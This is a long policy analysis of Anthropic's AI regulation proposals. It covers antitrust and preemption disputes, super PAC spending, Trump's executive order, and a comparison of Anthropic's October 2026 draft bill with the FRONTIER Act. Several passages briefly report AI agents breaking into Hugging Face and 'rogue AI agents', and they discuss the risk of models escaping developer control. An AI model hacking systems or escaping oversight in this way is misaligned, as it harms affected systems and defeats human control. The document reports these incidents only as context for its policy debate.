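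To show that commercial interests drive Anthropic's policy, a critic would need evidence that the company changes its position when those interests change. Losses and a proposal that suits the company aren't enough, because any frontier developer could be losing money and any careful one might make the same proposal.

An op-ed in the Washington Examiner counts trade restrictions among the protections and says Anthropic lacks confidence in its product without a "protective moat" of federal rules. Export controls on chips do raise costs for Anthropic's rivals, but mainly for Chinese labs. Small American developers keep their access to chips and may find more available.

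### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Amodei wants the leading labs to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between labs not to improve their products too quickly looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged this, writing that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the discussions or at least enabled them. Erickson calls this passage the strongest evidence for Sacks's case.

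The labs already have broad freedom to lobby together. In the coal case of 1965, the Supreme Court held that companies may jointly try to influence public officials even if they intend to eliminate competition. They generally can't reach the same result by private agreement, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger, which is close to what Amodei says about an AI race.

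If Congress thinks a race is dangerous, it has a strong reason to consider an exemption, because the labs' lawyers could otherwise block an agreement that would make everyone safer. According to Gold, the effort to put an exemption into the defence bill took on new significance as the safety debate grew.

Critics object that once competitors are allowed to discuss how fast to move, they can easily discuss prices, release dates or customers too. Wimbish and Dayen say "cartelization" is already under way, citing a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up an organisation to write standards for themselves. They want the government to apply existing laws instead. Erickson, a conservative, similarly favours product liability, which Amodei's essay doesn't mention. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would burden Anthropic more than a startup with few customers.

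Under existing law, though, courts mostly act after the damage is done, and a company can't pay more compensation than it is worth. A developer that might cause a trillion dollars of harm would go bankrupt long before it had paid for it all, so it has too little reason to prevent that harm. Liability therefore deals well with ordinary defects but poorly with the catastrophes that Anthropic says it wants to prevent. Congress could also adopt Anthropic's framework without giving up liability, since the framework would leave claims under state law in place.

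A narrow antitrust exemption could address some of the objections. In 2015 Congress allowed companies to share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, but stated that this did not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets. A similar law for AI could let labs exchange test results and warn one another about dangerous behaviour. An agreement on the speed of progress is much harder to distinguish from an ordinary agreement to limit competition, because labs compete on their models' capabilities.

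Smaller rivals might gain from a voluntary slowdown, because they could catch up while the leaders held back. The leaders therefore have a reason to want a law that also binds the companies behind them, and the cartel charge is strongest on this point. The safety argument supports the same law, because a slowdown achieves little if another developer builds the dangerous model a few months later.

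### Which rivals would lose

The usual reply to these critics is that the rules leave small companies alone. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (June 2026) described a congressional draft that focused mainly on frontier developers and did not directly cover most deployers, the businesses that use AI models rather than train them. Most AI startups build products on models from companies such as Anthropic instead of training frontier models themselves, so the rules would affect them mostly through higher prices or later releases.

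Erickson warns that if approval depends on model size, Anthropic "clears the threshold and startups do not". Taken literally, this gets the thresholds in Anthropic's proposal backwards, because a company below them is exempt from the duties. The more serious worry is about a startup that is growing towards the threshold or has raised a lot of money. The framework would cover a developer with no sales if it spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and trained a large enough model. Such a startup would not be small, and a fixed cost in the millions would be a minor part of its budget.

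Erickson names Meta as the competitor most at risk. Meta is much larger than Anthropic and can easily pay for audits, so the fixed-cost argument doesn't apply to it. He is mainly concerned about Meta's open models, which Anthropic and OpenAI can't buy or outspend. If audits and reports favour the biggest companies, Google has more to gain from them than Anthropic. So the argument that the rules would protect Anthropic from small rivals is weaker than the argument that they would protect developers of closed models from developers of open ones.

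Anthropic could face fines, critical reviews and blocking orders over Claude as readily as any rival could over its own model. Under the theory of raising rivals' costs, a company can still benefit from rules that burden it, but only if they hurt its rivals more. A power to block the most dangerous models would first affect the company with the most capable one, which in 2026 has often been Anthropic.

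Kahn answers the "DMV for AI" complaint by pointing out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei's preferred example, aviation, supports both sides. Flying became very safe under strict oversight, but Boeing and Airbus build most large passenger jets. The enormous cost of designing an aircraft probably explains more of this than certification does, but an industry can thrive and still be hard for new companies to enter.

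Erickson's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board doesn't settle whether the rules would favour Anthropic over smaller rivals. The Board controlled routes, fares and entry to the market. Congress removed those controls and closed the Board in 1985, but kept the separate agency that checks whether aircraft are safe. Regulators can therefore enforce safety standards without deciding how many competitors there should be. Anthropic's proposal is mostly this kind of regulation, although limits on the pace of progress would bring it closer to the Board's controls.

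### Why the motive doesn't settle the question

Axios predicted in June that the framework would bring new accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance. Anthropic and Amodei insist that their concern about safety is sincere. Outsiders can't easily check this, but legislators don't need to, because the motives behind a proposed rule don't determine whether it is a good one.

In 2009, for example, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker. Competitors nicknamed the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from the leading brand. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also supported the law. The competitors may have been right about who would profit from it, but that was a separate question from how many people would stop smoking or never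 start.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes a similar view of AI. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is sensible, because a company's interest in its own proposal is a reason to check each provision separately and ask whether the safety benefit would justify the provision if somebody else had written it. Outside audits do fairly well on this test, because they would burden Anthropic and could reveal things it would rather hide. The request for action against distillation deserves more suspicion, since it would require almost nothing of Anthropic.

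## The case for lighter federal rules

Leading the Future, the super PAC that Carson and Stewart set out to counter, launched in August 2025. It promised to fight any policy that would "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States in AI, or keep people from the technology's benefits. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said "a vast force out there" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*).

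The case for lighter federal rules rests mostly on the burden of complying with different state AI laws. A model offered online reaches all 50 states at once, so its developer must either follow every state's rules or stay out of some states. If the rules differ, the argument goes, the developer spends time and money on compliance that it could have spent on building, which gives China a better chance of catching up. Supporters want Congress to preempt the state laws with one national standard, but they disagree about how strict it should be.

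### Who wants it

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, is Leading the Future's largest donor. The firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, warned that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", and with it American economic strength and national security. The firm supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate removed after members of both parties objected. In *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, Pigman quotes Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and another backer of Leading the Future, as saying that "crazy populists" could be "about to break all of this".

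Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sounds milder than Leading the Future, the group to which he and his wife Anna gave $25 million. "Being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation," he said in early 2026, according to Quartz. In the autumn he signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on OpenAI's behalf, while Leading the Future was still opposing rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development, as Rozen (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*. Around the start of October he told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal messages to show that pressure from OpenAI staff led to the decision.

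OpenAI says that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. The company also says that it does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that it has not donated to candidates or campaigns.

OpenAI's policy has also changed. In March 2025 its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, asked the government for a "voluntary partnership" and relief from "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI now wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models. It supports preempting state laws on the same frontier risks, but only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". That condition is much closer to Anthropic's position than to a moratorium.

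Lehane calls the route to such a framework "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also called on Congress to make national safety rules mandatory, according to Forkast.

In a less flattering account, Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI says OpenAI worked to weaken California's SB 53 and the stricter bill before it, then pressed Governor Hochul to cut New York's law down to match California's. Both accounts could be true, because a company that wants a single standard has reason to make New York copy California and to keep the copied law mild.

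### The executive order of December 2025

The White House tried to act without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that leaving regulation to the states produces "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is hardest on start-ups, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. He wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead.

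Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for example, that a law interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal regulations. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to announce that states with such laws would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.

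The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was also to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when a state law that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Two of Trump's advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws. Their draft could not override state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres or the state's own use of AI.

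None of this cancels a state law. A president can tell his lawyers to sue, but a judge decides each case, and an agency can override a state only if Congress has given it that power. Trump partly concedes this in the order, writing that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard. OpenAI had said more plainly, in a submission to the federal government, that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The National Law Review noted that this would make it awkward for the company to argue that an order was enough.

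The threat to withhold money could still have led states to drop bills, but the administration was slow to carry it out. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published neither the list of onerous laws nor the notice on broadband funding, both due in March, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). This also held up the FCC, whose deadline ran from the list's publication, and the FTC had not issued its statement.

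States kept legislating in the meantime. Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that they had moved from the broad bills of earlier years, some of which governors had vetoed as too hard on the industry, to narrower ones on children's use of chatbots, AI in the workplace and catastrophic risk.

### How far the White House moved in 2026

At the start of the year, the administration opposed any checks on models before release. Its legislative framework still called for preempting state AI laws in general, but asked Congress to let states enforce generally applicable child protection laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the administration offered to accept the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital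 replicas of real people, and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws.

These concessions had little to do with frontier models. The larger change came after the Hugging Face break-in, when six technology executives signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement. They promised to work with "independent auditors" and to make sure their AI tools did not hack into systems "in unintended ways". By late 2026 the White House therefore agreed with Anthropic that outsiders should check frontier developers. It had not agreed that the law should require these checks, and it did not give up preemption in any of these steps. The agreement binds only the companies that sign it, so it does not resolve Amodei's worry about less careful competitors.

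### Leading the Future's money

Leading the Future started with a target of $100 million and soon began citing $125 million. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that it planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Pigman wrongly reported that it had raised that amount in the second half of 2025 "according to official filings". NOTUS reported that the year-end filing showed $50.3 million. Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman and the venture capital firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million, which made up nearly all of that total.

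Much of the difference was probably money that donors had promised but not paid. Quartz reported in February that Leading the Future expected at least $50 million more from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz by the end of March. The group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing for the first quarter, lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and nothing from the Brockmans. The group ended March with $51.1 million in cash.

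In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The affiliates include Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs issue campaigns and, like Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors. Outsiders can't check how much of the $140 million went to Build American AI, or how much had only been pledged.

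Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* put total receipts for the super PACs alone at $80.8 million in early December 2026. That total seems to count $5 million twice, once when the super PAC Leading the Future received it and again when the group passed it to Think Big, its affiliate for Democrats. The outside donors on the list gave about $75.9 million: $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $25 million from the Brockmans, and less than $1 million from everyone else.

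Public First Action's announced $80 million is close to that total, but the fair comparison is with the rival network's $140 million, because the $80 million is the group's own claim and includes money from undisclosed donors. Spending on candidates is easier to compare, because super PACs on both sides must report it. Citation Needed's *Networks* totaled it for both sides in early July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported how much cash those super PACs had at the end of June.

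| Measure | Leading the Future and affiliates | Public First Action and its super PACs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total raised, as announced | More than $140 million (April 2026) | More than $80 million (30 June 2026), plus Anthropic's $20 million in July |
| Super PAC cash, 30 June 2026 | $31.5 million in the lead committee alone | About $2.1 million in all three |
| Spent for or against candidates, early July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
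| Latest count of that spending | $37.6 million (early December) | $23.3 million (22 October) |

The two sides spent similar amounts during the primaries, although Public First Action's side had far less in its super PACs. The cash figures overstate the gap, because Public First Action can refill them from a balance it doesn't publish. It gave one super PAC nearly $10 million in the second quarter.

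Leading the Future then limited its spending. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. The investigation also found that the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which one watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) connects the limited spending to public anger about data centres and jobs.

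Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups the two networks together rather than treating them as opposites. It adds Anthropic's money to that of Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, for a total of more than $180 million, and objects that a few donors are drowning out everyone else.

### Do differing state laws slow AI down?

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills. Fortune reported 741 pending in March 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported more than 781 by the end of that month. These counts are weak evidence of a burden, because many bills overlap and developers don't have to comply with a bill unless it becomes law, which many never do.

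Trump's order includes no estimate of what complying with state laws costs. Its main example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump says might force models to give false answers. If he is right, that is a good reason to oppose the law, but not a patchwork of state laws, since a federal law with the same rule would have the same effect. The missing Commerce Department list was the government's best opportunity to show which state laws do harm and how.

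There is little evidence yet on whether state laws slow the development of frontier models. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026, so developers haven't had to follow a patchwork of state rules. The law was in force throughout the acceleration that Amodei described in September. This can't show how fast progress would have been without the law, but it makes a large slowdown hard to believe.

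The three laws are also more alike than those who warn of a patchwork suggest. They share a revenue threshold that exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties. A developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline meets them all, and a yearly audit done for Illinois doesn't break any rule in California. Complying with all three would add costs, but a company could do it with one compliance programme.

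The argument is stronger for other kinds of AI law. Rules on hiring software or children's chatbots can apply to small businesses that have no compliance department, and states have more freedom to define those products differently. The argument could also become stronger for frontier models if ten more states pass their own versions, each defining an audit differently. Waiting for proof of harm has a downside here, as Anthropic says it does with AI risk.

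Anthropic and its allies object, as they did in February, to removing state laws before there is anything to replace them. They don't argue that 50 different standards would be good. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, that little energy was going into "actually writing those standards" before the midterms. A moratorium on state laws passed without federal standards could have left frontier models with no binding safety law for ten years.

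One compromise is to preempt state laws for a limited time. A bipartisan House draft in June would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), though a safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. An expiry date would at least give the industry a reason to negotiate again.

Anyone who thinks the AI race with China is close enough for state disclosure rules to matter should be at least as worried about chip exports, because chips are a direct input to training and a safety report is mostly paperwork. Leading the Future and the White House treat those rules as a threat to a small American lead, but Pigman reported in February that the administration supported sending powerful Nvidia chips to China, while Amodei was lobbying for a ban.

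## The case that Anthropic asks for too little

In October 2026 some safety advocates accused Anthropic of wanting too little regulation, the opposite of Leading the Future's objection. They cited a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. They thought the draft was weaker than a bill already before the House and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

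### How the draft became public

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic's representatives had quietly pitched the draft to lawmakers, citing three people who knew about the effort (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The company confirmed this, and a spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, calling them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

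*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a confidential 37-page discussion draft, last edited on 29 September, that has no sponsor or bill number and never mentions Anthropic. The findings section is empty, and penalties, some time limits and a budget figure are blank or in brackets. Rijo treated the document as unverified because he had only a social media post linking it to the company. The spokesperson's confirmation and a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, each remove that doubt.

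Cimino wrote that policymakers had wanted to see how the framework might look as a bill, and that Anthropic had given a few offices "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". According to Cimino, this draft left out some things the company eventually wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement at length and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

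### From an evaluation to a court order

The draft would put the Department of Commerce in charge of regulating frontier models. Independent evaluators would register with the department and check each covered developer and its models every 180 days. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The term would cover only foreseeable and imminent risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

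To stop the model, Commerce would then have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, that the model was dangerous. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. If Commerce won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

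The draft would also stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which are the main subjects of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. Cimino adds that they would keep whistleblower laws and common-law liability, under which people can sue for harm without a special statute. But Hashim says the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

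### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

Critics usually compare Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced that bill on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The table compares the draft with the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

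| Provision | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may evaluate | Anyone who registers with Commerce; no licence and no federal standards | Organisations with a Commerce licence, which the department can revoke |
| Regular evaluations | Every 180 days | At least every six months, plus any extra ones that Commerce orders |
| Federal rulemaking | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce must set minimum requirements for evaluations and for developers' safety frameworks |
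| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| Length of suspension | 45 days at first | Up to 45 days under a provisional order, then 90 days at a time |
| Role of the court | Decides every question itself before any suspension | Reviews final orders and can overturn those that are unreasonable or unlawful |
| Other federal bodies | Cannot suspend a model | Cannot restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk; this applies to the president too |
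| State rules displaced | Safety disclosure, incident reporting, outside evaluation, and suspension for catastrophic risk | Safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation |

Both bills contain several provisions that drew attention in October. The FRONTIER Act has the same threshold of $1 billion or 50 people, and it also lets the government stop a model only if the danger is imminent. Under both bills, developers hire their own evaluators. Both would displace state law on the same three subjects, and the FRONTIER Act would do so without the three-year limit that Roll Call reported in the act's June forerunner.

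The FRONTIER Act does have a wider list of dangers. It includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and models that commit an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight. It also specifies penalties of up to $10 million a day for a developer that defies an emergency order, and up to ten years in prison for a person who does so wilfully.

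Anthropic's draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in other places. Hashim credits it with good provisions on developers' security and with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety framework to cover cybersecurity, among other subjects, but doesn't mention automated research. This omission is serious if Amodei is right that the recent acceleration comes mainly from AI systems helping to build their successors. The draft's lower compute and revenue thresholds would probably also bring more companies under regular outside evaluation.

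### Evaluators without a licence

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", because they could certify themselves. A developer has little reason to hire a strict evaluator if a lenient one is cheaper and satisfies the same law. Anthropic warned in its own framework that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators.

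A licence doesn't remove the temptation, since the developer would still choose the evaluator, but the risk of losing it gives the evaluator a good reason to report problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Commerce could revoke its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the evaluator showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

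But the FRONTIER Act weakens another incentive by protecting licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Bullock's objection is still a good reason to prefer licensing, but the quality of the evaluations would depend heavily on how willing Commerce was to revoke licences.

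Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states have an important role in setting standards for evaluators. This would let a state like Illinois fill the gap. But it is an odd solution for a federal bill, because evaluators could face different standards in different states, and this is one of the subjects where a single national standard would be most useful.

### Rules that only Congress could change

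The draft gives Commerce no power to update the standards as AI changes. Because it would also displace the state laws, stronger rules would need a new act of Congress. Hashim calls this "indefensible" for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, says anyone who wants to preempt state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

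Amodei's own mixed feelings about SB 1047 came partly from the same worry about writing fixed requirements into a statute.

The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary for AI security 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and the under secretary would have to review them every year. Commerce could also revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

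Relying too much on rulemaking has risks. Commerce missed its March deadline for listing onerous state AI laws, so it might also be late with these rules. The duty to hire a licensed evaluator would not begin until a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. Evaluators that only had to register could probably start sooner. An administration opposed to regulation could also write very weak requirements, and states would have no power to strengthen them. But a later administration could strengthen weak rules without waiting for Congress, which it could not do under Anthropic's draft.

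Cimino answered that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. That explains why the draft doesn't limit the speed of AI development, but not why it lacks rulemaking, which is an ordinary feature of American regulation and was in the FRONTIER Act two months before Anthropic last edited its draft.

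### Who should be able to stop a model

The sharpest disagreement is over the emergency power. If an evaluator finished an assessment on a Monday and concluded that a model already on sale could soon help someone release a biological weapon, either bill would require the evaluator to tell Commerce by Thursday.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop the model that day with a provisional order. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. No court could lift the order in the meantime, unless the developer claimed that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional.

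Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to prepare a petition and persuade a judge. The model could stay on sale until the judge ruled, unless the developer withdrew it. Both bills include a 45-day period, but the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act for that long before making a final order, while Anthropic's draft gives the department those 45 days only if it wins in court.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. A judge might well consider both anyway, since Commerce would already have to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. But that requirement makes the instruction harder to defend, because if Commerce has proved that more than 50 people could soon die, it is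 difficult to see why the developer's lost sales should matter much.

Cimino said Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace dangers. He thought a power to halt models needed protection against abuse, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used" when it is needed. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace comparison supports the other side. The labor secretary also has to go to court over an imminent danger, but can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, so the dangerous activity stops before the case is argued. Mowshowitz also thinks workplace accidents are the wrong model for irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent loss of control over AI.

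Anthropic has good reason to worry about abuse. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that in practice forced the company to withdraw a model from the public, as LawAI describes. The FRONTIER Act would give the same department a formal power to do this, and the secretary could choose the official who hears the developer's appeal. The bill does include some protections, since the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts and would have to notify Congress of every order within three days. But 45 days without judicial review is a long time for a company that depends on sales of its newest model.

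Even so, a developer whose model is wrongly suspended loses money and customers, while a delay in stopping a dangerous model could kill many people. That favours suspending the model first and letting a judge review the decision within days. Neither bill does this, because the FRONTIER Act would keep the courts out for too long and Anthropic's draft would involve them too early.

Calvin also argued that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict a frontier model. His argument is most convincing for state courts, which have general powers to order people to stop dangerous conduct and would lose those powers in cases based on catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how readily a state judge would use them against an AI developer, so it is hard to say how much protection the public would lose. At the federal level, the draft would add an explicit power to suspend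 models, though with demanding requirements for using it, and would take powers away from agencies other than Commerce.

Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. According to Reuters' summary, however, the text would bar every department and agency except Commerce from suspending a model, which seems to conflict with the claim about other national security powers. The claim about export controls could still be true, because Commerce administers many of them. The FRONTIER Act appears stricter than Anthropic's draft on this point. It would make the emergency order the only way for anyone in the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose either.

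### The harm threshold

Cimino defended the figures of $1 billion and 50 people by saying that Anthropic took them directly from California law, but he also said it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz thinks the complaints that the figures are too high are valid, but says they were already valid when safety advocates accepted the figures as a compromise with industry. He thinks the balance of power has changed since then, and that people can now point to real incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, when they argue their case.

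In California, the figures help define the risks that a developer must cover in its safety framework, so a high threshold means only that the framework can leave out some smaller dangers. In Anthropic's draft, they determine when the government may intervene, and the danger must also be imminent. A model likely to cause $600 million of damage in a cyberattack next week would not qualify, and neither would one that might kill thousands of people in two years. The Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage, so Commerce would have had to show that the same agents were about to do something far worse.

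This is a weakness of the FRONTIER Act too, but that bill has other ways to deal with smaller or slower dangers. An evaluator would recommend corrective action, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about each recommendation. The evaluator would then report whether the response was enough. It would judge the developer by whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, even if the danger was not imminent. A developer could still ignore the advice, but Commerce would know and the public would see a redacted report.

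### Was the draft a mistake or a position?

Hashim thinks the draft shows Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He suggests that the company wants to protect itself after its treatment by a "capricious executive branch". He quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

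Hashim also objects to the timing. Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill before a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents and public warnings from AI company employees. He thinks Congress was open to stronger legislation by October, and that a weak law could use up that opportunity. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may circulate a bill without including everything it wants. But lawmakers treat such a bill as a starting point for bargaining, and he takes it as a sign of what Anthropic would settle for.

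Amodei answered in a long post on X on 7 December. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about frontier AI legislation, but that the company now had to be judged by its actions, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei thanked Bullock and his colleagues for their work on strong guardrails but strongly disagreed with how he described the company's past and future. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of the post.

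Amodei wrote that the October text was not a full legislative package or even a first draft of one. He said some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language, and his team had mistakenly made the text look like a complete bill and written the preemption clause too broadly. He took final responsibility for both mistakes. He said he had not read the text because Anthropic was not making a major effort to pass it. For a real bill, he wrote, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress and probably published the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) summarises his position as saying that the team went beyond its task while the company's policy stayed the same.

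The document supports some of this. Its findings are unwritten and its penalties are blank, and a company ready to push a bill through Congress would normally have completed both. But in October Anthropic's spokesperson called the text "this bill" and urged Congress to act on its policies. An unfinished draft can also influence legislation, particularly if it reaches the few offices working on the subject.

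Some evidence also suggests that the limits on the government's blocking power were deliberate. In July, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power and pushed for public disclosure of the risks of its systems. The report is second-hand, relaying unnamed sources from Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, but it matches the October draft. Amodei listed only one of the draft's main weaknesses, the preemption clause, among his team's mistakes, so he may still think that a court should decide first.

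His best evidence against the charge of weakness is Anthropic's record in the states. He wrote that he had personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047 in 2024 and called California's governor to restate the company's position, because he thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral. After SB 53 became law, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believes it was key to passing the Illinois law. A company that only wanted weak rules would not do this. But the October draft would have displaced the main duties in the Illinois law, including the yearly audit, less than three months after the governor signed it.

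华尔街见闻 reported that the post had drawn nearly 1.9 million views and criticism from the opposite direction, with many critics asking why the head of a private AI company was designing American laws at all.

### The promise on preemption

In October, Cimino restated Anthropic's February promise, saying that since 2024 the company had accepted preemption only in return for "a very strong federal standard", and that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". Mowshowitz replied that this draft was not such a standard.

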